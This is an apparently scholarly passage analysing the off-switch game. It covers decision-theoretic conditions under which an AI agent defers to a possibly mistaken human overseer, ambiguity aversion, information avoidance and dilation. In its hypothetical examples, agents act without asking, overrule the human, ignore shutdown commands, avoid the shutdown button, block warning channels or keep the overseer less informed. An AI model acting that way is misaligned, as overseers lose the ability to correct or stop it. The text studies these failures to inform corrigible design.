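Telling the agent to break ties by deferring works only if asking Alice doesn't lower the payoff. Suppose each question lowers it by 0.1. With the models from 0 to 20 and from -10 to 90, maxmin Rob now books without asking (10 against 9.9). With model A and the model from -100 to 0, Rob switches itself off, because deferring scores -0.1. A Bayesian with equal weights would still ask in both cases.

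The dominance argument no longer applies, because deferring has a slightly lower payoff than acting whenever Alice would have said yes. Whether the agent defers then depends on the models and the rule. For every rule in the first table, a fixed penalty lowers the score of deferring by that amount, so the leads in the table's last column are also the largest penalties those agents would accept.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a case with higher stakes. A warehouse robot can see that a shelf bracket is about to give way and that a fast retrieval would probably topple the stack. The retrieval has an average value of -840 for one type of operator and does no net harm for another. The robot doesn't know which type it works for, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator understands the question as a warning, asking is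 worthwhile only when the chance of the first type exceeds 100/840, or about 12%; below that, the robot goes ahead without asking.

Ambiguity would make this robot ask more often. If it knew only that the chance lay between 5% and 50%, a maxmin version would compare its two moves at 50%, where asking prevents a loss of 420 in exchange for a loss of 100. Tong's robot has no option to switch itself off, so maxmin's pessimism can only push it towards asking.

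Designers who add doubt to make an agent defer more can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. More uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to allow shutdown, but its average value to the customer was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

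### Dominance and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the value-of-information theorem, which concerns an expected-utility maximiser that receives information, revises its beliefs and then chooses for itself. The theorem can fail for ambiguity-averse agents that keep the final choice. The dominance argument avoids this problem because Alice makes the final choice once Rob proposes the booking. Rob only has to compare three fixed sets of payoffs, and doesn't need to revise its beliefs or predict its own later decisions.

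This limits the objection that cautious agents might not defer. Neth gives two main reasons to doubt the original guarantee: agents might not value learning, and the overseer's signal might be misleading. The first applies to ambiguity-averse agents and to agents that aren't certain to revise their probabilities correctly, which is computationally very hard in general. But Neth also points out that deferring, unlike learning, changes the agent's options, since Rob can't hear Alice refuse and then book anyway. If her answer takes effect automatically, aversion to information is no longer a reason to avoid deferring. That leaves only the possibility of a misleading answer, which a faultless overseer rules out.

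### What the argument assumes

The answer must be binding, and asking must cause no loss or delay. If the last room might sell while Alice thinks it over, an approved booking may be worth less than an instant one. Asking must also not change her preferences, though Neth notes that a proposal could. Alice must also look at each proposal. The model in *The Oversight Game* reduces to the off-switch game only if the human always exercises oversight and the result is always either the proposed action or shutdown.

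Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats as a condition of their result. If the agent could get the overseer's information from another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. When the overseer never errs and asking loses no utility, this plan can at best tie with deferring, because a single action that either happens or doesn't can never yield more than max(U, 0). If asking the overseer does lose utility and the other source loses less, the agent would prefer the other source.

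The most demanding assumption is that the overseer never errs, which requires more than rationality. Tong also considers an operator who doesn't take the robot's question as a warning. The operator thinks the retrieval has a 70% chance of being safe, with a gain of 430 to her, and a 30% chance of being hazardous, with a loss of 840. Its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it, and the stack would probably fall.

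## What changes when the overseer may be wrong?

Suppose Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. With probability ε she refuses a booking she would have liked, and with the same probability she approves one she will regret. If Rob defers, it keeps only a share 1 − ε of the expected gain G and suffers a share ε of the expected loss L:

value of deferring = (1 − ε)G − εL

Deferring no longer dominates the other two moves, so Rob has to compare them. Acting without asking is still worth G − L and switching off is still worth zero. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting when

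ε ≤ L/(G + L)

and at least as good as switching off when

ε ≤ G/(G + L)

The table shows both limits for models A and B and for a gloomier model C, with a range from -60 to 40. (This C replaces the earlier one, which came from an angry review.)

| Model | G | L | Highest ε at which deferring matches acting | Highest ε at which deferring matches switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (-10 to 90) | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
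| B (-40 to 60) | 18 | 8 | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| C (-60 to 40) | 8 | 18 | 69.2% | 30.8% |

The two limits add up to 100%, so the lower one is never above 50%. It reaches 50% when G equals L, that is, when Rob can't tell whether the booking would do more good than harm. The more confident Rob is in either direction, the fewer mistakes it tolerates before it prefers to decide alone.

### A confident agent and a 1.2% error rate

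Neth calculated that the Rob who believes model A does better by booking without asking if Alice errs more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer might mislead Rob because the channel is noisy, or because she lies, deceives herself about what she wants or answers strategically. Engineers may be able to fix the channel, but the other problems are harder.

At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7 and booking is worth 40. If Alice refused, Rob would think it 84.5% likely that she really disliked the hotel. Rob would still book, because an unwanted booking loses only 5 on average while a welcome one gains 45, which gives booking despite her refusal an expected value of about 2.8.

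An error rate of 1.2% may be too pessimistic for a simple yes-or-no question, but Neth argues that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, as long as Rob is confident enough. If Rob's range ran from -1 to 99, for instance, the limit would be about 0.01%, or one mistake in ten thousand answers.

Another objection is that Rob is right not to defer to someone who is likely to be mistaken. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior, the probabilities it starts with, is reasonable. But once Alice can err, whether Rob lets itself be switched off depends on that prior. The off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and a good prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

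The formula supports Neth's argument, because G and L both come from the prior. High stakes don't make an agent more willing to ask unless its prior includes them. Suppose model A also included a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 10,000. L would rise from 0.5 to about 10.5, and Rob would tolerate an error rate of up to 20.6%. Neth imagines an AI system that is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the system's prior gives almost no weight to people hating an orange sky, L is small and the system goes ahead without asking.

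Designers could try to make an agent ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this would work, since many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of human psychology.

### Which mistakes matter

Alice need not make both kinds of mistake equally often. Wängberg and colleagues allow the overseer's reliability to differ between good and bad actions, which gives

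value of deferring = (1 − rate of wrong refusals) × G − (rate of wrong approvals) × L

If Alice never refuses a good booking, deferring is at least as good as acting, because even if she approves every bad one, Rob gets the same result as it would without asking. So an agent has reason to bypass an overseer only if she might refuse a good action. If Alice never approves a bad booking, deferring is at least as good as switching off, no matter how many good ones she refuses. Under model A, a one-percentage-point increase in wrong refusals lowers the value of deferring 81 times as much as the same increase in wrong approvals.

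*Human Control* (2023) includes a similar condition, that the human never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better. It is one of four conditions that together ensure that a value-learning agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would request it.

The size of the mistakes matters too. Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as someone who, with some probability, does the opposite of what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic. A person who wants the hotel badly is less likely to refuse it by accident than one who hardly cares. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model with this property, in which the chance of a wrong answer is

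1 / (1 + exp(|U|/β))

and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, Alice is wrong 27% of the time about a booking worth 5 to her, but only about once in 8,000 times about one worth 45. If model A is right, she errs on 6.3% of all proposals, which is about five times the limit that Neth found. Deferring is nevertheless worth 40.2, slightly more than the 40 from booking outright, because nearly all her mistakes concern bookings that make little difference to her. An overall error rate can therefore make an overseer look much less useful than she is.

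For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general formula:

incentive to defer = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The approval curve gives the probability that the human approves an action, given its value, and its slope measures how strongly her answer responds to that value. A correction is any answer that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random. A robot with no uncertainty has σ² = 0, so nothing offsets this loss, and it defers only to a human who never errs. If μ is zero, the robot expects to lose nothing from random corrections, so it defers to anyone whose answers are better than random.

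### When the error rate is also uncertain

Rob is unlikely to know Alice's error rate, ε, exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by suggesting that researchers look for robot policies that are robust to a class of human policies. One simple version is a maxmin rule over every model on the list and every error rate from zero to a maximum, ε-max. The value of deferring falls as ε rises, so its worst case is always at ε-max.

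| Models on the list | ε-max | Defer | Act without asking | Switch off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 38.45 | 40 | 0 | act |
| A and B | 5% | 16.7 | 10 | 0 | defer |
| A and B | 40% | 7.6 | 10 | 0 | act |
| A, B and C | 5% | 6.7 | -10 | 0 | defer |
| A, B and C | 40% | -2.4 | -10 | 0 | switch off |

With model A alone and an error rate of up to 5%, Rob books without asking. Adding model B makes Rob defer, because the booking is much riskier in the worst case and even a fallible check is valuable. If Alice might be wrong 40% of the time, the check is no longer good enough and Rob goes back to booking. Adding model C makes booking look bad as well, so Rob switches itself off.

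Doubt about the objective makes deferring more attractive relative to acting, while doubt about the overseer makes it less attractive. The maxmin rule responds to both, so a designer who makes an agent more pessimistic in general, without specifying what about, can't predict from this whether it will defer more or less often.

Doubt about the overseer can make a more cautious rule lead to less oversight, and this is clearest when nothing else is uncertain. Suppose Rob fully trusts model B and knows only that Alice's error rate lies between zero and 40%. A Bayesian Rob that treats every rate in this range as equally likely uses the average, 20%. Deferring is then worth 12.8 and booking without asking is worth 10, so it asks. The maxmin Rob uses the worst rate, 40%, and values deferring at 7.6, so it books without asking.

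When the doubt is instead about the objective, a maxmin Rob defers more readily than a Bayesian. At a known error rate of 5%, a Bayesian with models A and B defers only if it gives model B a weight of at least about 19%. At a weight of 10%, it values booking at 37 and deferring at 36.3, so it books. A maxmin Rob defers at this error rate however unlikely it considers model B. If the two models have equal weight, the Bayesian defers at error rates up to 12.7%, while the maxmin Rob defers at rates up to 30.8%.

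Another limit holds whichever models the agent considers. If the overseer errs half the time, deferring is worth half as much as acting under every model, and at higher error rates even less. The worst case of deferring is then at most half the worst case of acting. If the worst case of acting is positive, acting is better than deferring, and if it is negative, switching off is at least as good as deferring. A maxmin agent that can't rule out an overseer who errs half the time therefore never strictly prefers to defer, whatever errors in its own objective it considers possible. This reasoning applies even more strongly if the agent considers that the overseer may be hostile or captured.

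The multiplier rule allows for both doubts in a different way. The reference model now includes Alice's error rate, and the imaginary opponent can distort both the value of the booking and the chance that her answer is right. For model A, the highest error rate at which Rob defers depends on θ as follows:

| θ | Highest error rate at which Rob defers | Choice above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.2% | act |
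| 20 | 4.1% | act |
| 5 | 20.5% | act |
| 1 | 0.4% | switch off |

A moderate fear of misspecification makes Rob far more tolerant of Alice's mistakes, because the opponent mainly raises the chance that the booking is bad. When the fear is extreme, at θ = 1, the opponent can also inflate the small probability that Alice approves a bad booking, with little penalty. Rob then trusts neither itself nor Alice, and an error rate of half a percent is enough to make it switch off. An agent is therefore most willing to ask when its fear is somewhere between none and extreme.

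### Learning from someone who errs

In these examples, Rob is given its models and error rates. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, describes how a robot could learn a human's preferences from her choices. First, chance determines her tastes and the errors she will make. She then sends the robot a message made up of choices between pairs of options. In the running example, the options are risotto recipes, and she might choose 6.5 units of butter over 3.5. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility for every recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then cook a new recipe, keep to the best one she already knows, or let her choose between them.

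She is "boundedly rational", meaning that random noise affects how she values each recipe, so she errs mostly when two recipes are almost equally good. If the robot is certain of her tastes, deferring to her is never optimal, because the robot already knows the better recipe and she will sometimes pick the worse one. If the robot is uncertain, deferring is optimal when its expected payoff is at least as high as that of each of the other two moves. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible human to be optimal, but doesn't guarantee it, which matches the threshold above.

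They also show that the human gains nothing by lying, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff. Within the game, this removes one of the causes of misleading answers that Neth lists. The result depends on the robot sharing her goals. They leave open a proof for repeated games in which her choices contain random errors.

A second version replaces the random noise with a limit on how small a difference she can detect. If two recipes are too close for her to tell apart, she selects both. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for her imprecision. Whether the robot judges deferring by the lower payoff or the higher one, uncertainty is still necessary for keeping the off switch when the human's rationality is limited.

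Some options may also be incomparable because the human cares about several things, such as taste and health, and has no fixed rule for trading one against another. With several utilities, the robot can rule out a move only if another move is better by the robot's standard of dominance. A robot with no uncertainty still rejects deferring to a boundedly rational human. Whether an uncertain robot defers depends on the case.

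A human who has to choose between incomparable options may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes her look boundedly rational to the robot. Developers commonly train language models on comparisons in which people must pick one of two answers. An agent that learned from such data could mistake a lack of preference for unreliability, overestimate ε and defer less than it should. As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues let the agent represent incomplete preferences.

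They tested the single-utility version in 1,000 simulations. In each one, a robot received 30 noisy choices generated from a random utility function and picked one of the three moves. They compared four ways of estimating the human's utilities. One used only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to an ordinary neural network, and the other three kept some measure of uncertainty. The robot without a measure of uncertainty never deferred. This follows from the theorem, so it is more a check on the theory than independent evidence. The other three methods differed in accuracy and computing time but led to fairly similar decisions, so a rough estimate of uncertainty may be good enough, at least in this small simulated setting.

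The simulations assumed that both players know the correct prior, which the three researchers say is unlikely in real applications. They ask whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring, which would address Neth's concern directly, but they leave that question to future work.

### Obeying orders and noticing a bad model

Milli and colleagues study advisory deference, with a robot that need not follow the human's orders. They define the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward the robot earns over one that always obeys. With a correct model, the best possible robot never does worse than the obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The more irrational the human is, the larger the advantage eventually becomes. But the robot also learns more slowly from a more irrational human, so the advantage may be smaller in the short run.

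This result gives a reason not to build robots that always obey, but it depends on the robot having a correct model of human preferences and behaviour. Milli and colleagues think this model will almost certainly be wrong. They simulated choices among ten actions, each described by ten features the human might care about. If the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. If the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features in the robot's model.

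Errors about the overseer had a different effect, which depended on how the robot estimated her preferences. Some robots chose the preferences that best explained her orders, ignoring prior beliefs. Such a robot behaves the same way even if it is wrong about how noisy her orders are, as long as her errors follow the assumed pattern. The Bayesian robot, which is optimal when its model is correct, can behave differently if it makes the same mistake. The simpler method can therefore be safer when the robot misjudges the human's reliability.

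The simpler robot is also at least as likely to follow the first order it receives, because it can usually find some preferences under which that order is best. Milli and colleagues base a test on this. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, its model probably lacks something the human cares about, and it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Unlike a permanently pessimistic robot, it becomes more obedient only if it finds evidence that its model is bad.

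### Errors the agent doesn't suspect

Carey argues that the test can miss errors elsewhere in the system. For example, a robot might give a good action and a bad one the same label, so that it can't tell them apart. After watching the human choose the good action, it would predict her choices perfectly and pass the test, but carry out the bad action from then on. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently while its model appeared to work.

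Carey's main example is a robot with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. One plan is worth either +2 or -50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The sign error turns the -50 into +54. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the plan is harmful, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other games can add to it. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. The faulty robot calculates that the plan has no possible loss, so L and the highest tolerable error rate, L/(G + L), are both zero. Since the robot assumes that the human occasionally errs, it always has a reason to overrule her.

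Carey's faulty robot has a single reward function and treats it as certain. A maxmin rule would help only if the robot's list of possible reward functions also included the correct one.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can secure an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid reaching the point where she can give the command, the faulty robot does so and the protection fails. A large reward for shutting down removes the incentive to avoid the command but makes a correctly working robot shut down too. Carey also considers a reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the button is slightly penalized, but fails if avoiding it slightly benefits the robot, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

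Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, combined with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. The module would still have to work if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contained large errors.

### Overseers who lack information

Even an overseer who reasons perfectly can give wrong answers if the agent knows something that she doesn't. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, the user refuses on the old operating system and approves on the new one. Both answers are correct for new-style code and wrong for old-style code, so from the assistant's point of view, the same rational user has an error rate of 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The assistant therefore asks only about new-style code.

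Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer, with no loss to either side, if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant never defers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. They show this with a variant in which there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

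| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | -5 |
| 1.1 | -2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best joint plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. Always asking would yield 7/6, because she can decide better when she knows that the code is type B, and she can infer this from being asked only if the assistant doesn't ask about type A.

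Better communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is again an optimal plan in which it always defers. Partial transparency therefore doesn't reliably bring the assistant closer to full deference. More information never makes the best joint plans perform worse, so a designer who looks only at performance wouldn't notice the loss of oversight.

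These plans require the human to infer something from the assistant's decision to ask. Many people wouldn't, and the surprising effects on deference also occur with a human who ignores the assistant's behaviour. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

Tong shows that an agent may stop asking because it expects the overseer to say yes. The warehouse operator would approve the risky retrieval, because she would step in only if she thought a hazard was more than 34% likely. Asking her would bring a penalty and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead even though it has seen the hazard. If she took the question as a warning, she would stop the retrieval, and their average payoff would be 96 higher than if the robot always went ahead.

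Over repeated rounds, the operator can see what happens after retrievals and learn to intervene. The robot can also ask her even when it expects no correction, so that she takes its next question more seriously. This second method takes effect one round later, which may be too late if the first accident is serious.

With several agents, a lower error rate doesn't always lead to more deference. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied two robots that can each act or let a human choose for them. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, under some conditions one became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. This can't happen with a single agent whose beliefs about the action are fixed, because the value of deferring always falls as ε rises, while the values of acting and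 switching off stay the same. With two robots, each one's best choice also depends on what the other does, so a threshold derived for one agent may not apply to either of them.

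## Would an ambiguity-averse agent want to hear the overseer's answer?

Hearing Alice's answer can hurt Rob if he is ambiguity-averse, even under advisory deference, which lets him ignore anything unhelpful in it. It is a theorem that hearing her can never hurt an expected-utility maximiser in the same position.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, although Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it, as Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes. An agent will learn one of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, E, and then pick an option f from a fixed list. Good proved that

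sum over E of p(E) × (max over f of E[f | E]) ≥ max over f of E[f]

The left side is the value of choosing after hearing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that hears the evidence but still picks the option it would choose now gets the value on the right. Picking the best option for each piece of evidence is at least as good.

The theorem requires that the evidence be free and not change the agent's options or what it values. The agent must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that the theorem fails under several alternatives to expected utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Ambiguity-averse agents can avoid evidence even when nothing about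 it is misleading.

### How evidence can widen the range of probabilities

Suppose Rob can take an action that is worth 12 if a fair coin, marked 0 on one side and 1 on the other, matches a hidden bit, and -8 if it doesn't. Rob knows only that the probability p that the bit is 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and it has one model for each value in that range.

Before Rob sees the coin, the chance of a match is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Acting is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 under every model, so a maxmin Rob acts.

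Now suppose Rob sees that the coin shows 1. The chance of a match is p, which could be as low as 0.1, so the worst-case expected payoff from acting is 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 8 = −6. If the coin shows 0, the chance of a match is 1 − p and the worst case is again −6. Either way, Rob declines to act and gets zero. If Rob can predict this, it would give up as much as 2 units of payoff to avoid seeing the coin.

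This effect is called dilation, and it occurs when evidence widens the range of probabilities for an event, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Here the chance of a match goes from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies the effect. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision and notes that it conflicts with Good's result.

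No single model in Rob's set gives a reason to avoid seeing the coin. A Bayesian who puts p at 0.5 gains nothing by looking, but one who puts it at 0.9 would act only if the coin shows 1, which raises the expected payoff from 2 to 5. The maxmin Rob loses by looking because its worst model changes with the coin. The worst value of p is 0.1 when the coin shows 1 and 0.9 when it shows 0. No value of p makes acting bad on both sides, so acting whatever the coin shows is a hedge, which Rob loses once it sees the coin.

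So8res gives a similar case with money in a post on the forum LessWrong. A coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, and a bet on either heads or tails costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. A maxmin agent refuses either bet alone, because each loses 6 cents on average in its worst case, but it accepts both together for a certain profit of 10 cents.

The table applies other rules to Rob's coin. The smooth and averaging agents give equal weight to two models, p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The last two rules use the same two models without weights. The multiplier agent has a single reference model, p = 0.5.

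| Rule | Score of acting before seeing the coin | Score of acting after seeing it | Choice after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 2 | 2 | act |
| Multiplier rule, θ = 40 | 0.76 | 0.76 | act |
| Smooth ambiguity, ξ = 10 | 2 | -0.9 | decline |
| Maxmin | 2 | -6 | decline |
| Set of models plus misspecification, θ = 40 | 0.76 | -6.4 | decline |

The difference comes from fear of ambiguity, since an agent that fears only misspecification of a single reference model treats the coin as irrelevant. This agrees with a general result in Li's *Preferences for Information and Ambiguity* (2013), which finds that agents using the multiplier rule are neutral towards partial information, whereas for maxmin agents aversion to ambiguity and aversion to partial information are closely connected.

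Li also points out that an agent's ambiguity can persist if it leads the agent to avoid information, even in a stable environment where the agent might be expected to learn the ambiguity away over time.

### When the answer is advisory

Suppose Alice can see both the coin and the bit, and so knows whether they match. If her answer is binding, Rob gets 12 half the time and zero otherwise, which is worth 6 under every model, well above the 2 from acting without asking. If her answer is only advisory, Rob still gets 6, because he learns for certain whether the action is good. A maxmin agent has no reason to avoid an answer that resolves everything relevant to its choice.

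Partial or unreliable answers are harder cases, but if Rob hears only "yes" or "no", information aversion alone still doesn't stop a maxmin agent from deferring. Suppose Rob strictly prefers a binding answer to both acting and switching off. Because the binding answer beats switching off, it has positive value under every model, so an approved action is worth taking under every model and Rob would take it voluntarily. Because the binding answer also beats acting, a refused action has negative expected value under the model that is worst for acting, so Rob would drop it voluntarily too.

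The problem appears when Rob learns more than Alice's verdict. Suppose Alice is right 80% of the time, her errors are independent of the coin and the bit, and she explains her answer by telling Rob which side the coin shows. If p is 0.1 and the coin shows 1, a "yes" from Alice raises the chance of a match only from 10% to 31%. Acting is then worth -1.8, so a maxmin Rob declines even though she said yes. It also declines if she says no.

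| What Rob hears | Binding answer | Advisory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's verdict | 4 | 4 |
| Alice's verdict and the coin | 4 | 0 |

Acting without asking is worth 2. Rob would therefore submit to a binding answer with an explanation, but would rather act without asking than hear the same answer and explanation as advice. In this example, Rob accepts a binding answer if Alice errs less than 40% of the time, but wants advice with the explanation only if she errs less than about 14% of the time.

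Information aversion is therefore mainly an obstacle when advice comes with further partial information. This is likely in practice, since people usually give reasons and an agent may notice things while it waits.

Making the answer binding solves the problem only if Rob can't undo the arrangement later. After hearing "yes" and seeing the coin, Rob would rather switch off than carry out the approved action. That does little harm if switching off is safe. But suppose the payoffs were reversed, so that carrying on with a task was worth zero for certain and shutting down was worth 12 or -8, depending on the coin and the bit. An agent that had agreed to shut down on Alice's order, and then saw the coin, would score shutting down at -1.8 and prefer to carry on. Dilation can therefore give an agent a new reason to resist the off switch when shutting down has uncertain consequences.

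A maxmin agent can be averse to free information only if it would otherwise go ahead. If its best uninformed move is to switch off, the information can't lower its score, because the agent will act after hearing it only if acting is worth at least zero under every model. The agents that avoid information are therefore the ones an overseer would most want to reach. They have a reason to act before a warning arrives, or to block the channel that would carry it.

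### Committing to a plan before hearing the answer

Rob's difficulty comes from what it will do after seeing the coin. If it could commit itself beforehand, it would have four plans to compare:

| Plan | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Act whatever the coin shows | 2 |
| Act only on a 1 | -3 |
| Act only on a 0 | -3 |
| Never act | 0 |

The best plan is worth 2, the same as Rob gets without seeing the coin, so Rob would no longer give up anything to avoid seeing it.

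This is an instance of a broader result about comparing sources of information. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source is worth at least as much as another to every expected-utility maximiser exactly when the second is a "garbled" version of the first, with noise added. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, report that Çelen extended this to maxmin agents in 2012, and they extend it further to a large family that includes the smooth and multiplier rules. A more informative source is never worth less, because it lets the agent carry out every plan that the noisier source allows, and having more plans to choose from can't lower the value of the best one.

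So a maxmin agent that can commit to a plan never does worse with a more reliable overseer. Commitment also solves the problem of Alice's explanations. If Rob will learn both her verdict and the result of the coin toss, its best plan is to follow the verdict whatever the coin shows, and that plan is worth 4.

But an agent can be willing to listen without deferring. When Rob sees only the coin, its best plan is to ignore what it sees. Commitment makes the agent stop avoiding information, but the agent follows the overseer only if her answer is good enough.

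Li and Zhou's result also assumes that the agent knows how likely each signal is in each state, so Rob would have to know Alice's error rate. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) studies agents with only partial knowledge about their signals and finds that information can have negative value, depending on the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

### Agents that cannot commit

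Without commitment, Li and Zhou's result fails in general. Siniscalchi explains why using two properties that every expected-utility maximiser has. Consequentialism means a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on past decisions or events that didn't occur. Dynamic consistency means the agent remains willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Together, these properties are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle plus the usual way of updating, so an agent that violates the principle must give up at least part of one of them. A theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

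Siniscalchi's own approach drops dynamic consistency. The agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, as Rob does by paying not to see the coin. On this view, information itself never has negative value. Rob is paying for commitment, because staying ignorant is the only way it can make itself act whichever way the coin lands. A naive agent that didn't foresee its change of mind would look at the coin for free and then decline. Both Siniscalchi and the critics of ambiguity aversion reject this naivety, which can lead an agent to choose dominated options.

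Epstein and Schneider instead restrict the agent's set of models. Their condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to contain every combination of the beliefs the agent might hold after each signal. Rob's set is not rectangular because it lacks a model in which the bit probably differs from the coin whichever side comes up. With that model included, acting would be worth -6 even before Rob saw the coin, so Rob would decline from the start and have no reason to avoid looking.

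This makes Rob consistent by making it more pessimistic, and the pessimism can also eliminate binding deference. Suppose Rob expects to hear both Alice's verdict and the coin, and designers enlarge its set of models until it is rectangular for those signals. The worst case after a "yes" is now -1.8 for heads and tails at once. Alice approves half the time, so a binding answer is worth about -0.9, down from 4, and Rob switches itself off.

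The third approach keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. One version comes from infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). The framework is meant for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. The agent still judges a plan by its worst case, but when it learns something, it also keeps track of the value each model assigned to the branches it has ruled out.

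In the coin example, Rob plans to act on both sides. Suppose it then sees a 1. Rob still counts the plan's value on the other side, which is 0.5 × (12 − 20p), or 6 − 10p, under each model. Acting now adds 0.5 × (20p − 8), or 10p − 4, for a total of 2 whatever p is. Declining adds nothing, which leaves 6 − 10p, or −3 in the worst case. Rob therefore acts as planned and has no reason to avoid the coin.

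The drawback is that Rob's choice now depends on something that didn't happen. If Rob had been unable to act on a 0, the value kept from that branch would be zero, and acting on a 1 would be worth -3 in the worst case. Rob would then decline, even though its evidence and remaining payoffs were the same as before. To predict the agent's next move, an overseer would have to know the plan it started with. Dynamic consistency helps her if that plan was to defer, because the agent won't later want to abandon it, but the agent would also stick to a plan to ignore her.

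### Do people avoid information?

Experiments suggest that some people do. *A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) used two urns with 21 balls each. Five balls were green and marked 1, and five were blue and marked 2. The other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. Participants could bet on "1 or 2", which won with probability 10/21, or on "3 or 4", which won with probability 11/21. A winning bet paid €10 and a losing bet paid €4.

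For the first urn, participants chose a bet without knowing the colour of the drawn ball. For the second, they learned the colour before choosing, and every payoff was €0.50 higher. Learning the colour makes the known odds unknown. For instance, if the ball is green, the chance that it is a 3 could be anything from zero to 11/16. Participants then chose which of their two bets to keep.

Of the 115 participants, 61.7% kept the bet on the first urn and so gave up €0.50 to avoid knowing the colour. An expected-utility maximiser would never do this. A maxmin agent might, since one that thought the urn held between four and seven balls marked 3 would want at least €0.48 in compensation for learning the colour. Among participants whose other choices showed ambiguity aversion, 76.9% avoided the information.

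These figures support a link between the two attitudes, but ambiguity aversion can't be the whole explanation. Just over half of the people who avoided the information were neutral towards ambiguity in the other tasks. About 54% of all the neutral participants avoided it, close to what random choice would produce. In the published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023) conclude that information has negative value when it makes hedging impossible. They also report that neither a dislike of complexity nor messages of uncertain reliability could reproduce the result.

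*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) directly tested messages of uncertain reliability, which is closer to the position of an agent that doesn't know how far to trust its overseer. The 91 participants bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then reported the colour, but whether the report was true depended on a chip from a bag of unknown composition. Under the usual ways of updating a set of models, any message makes the odds ambiguous, so ambiguity-averse people should value the bet less afterwards and pay not to receive the message.

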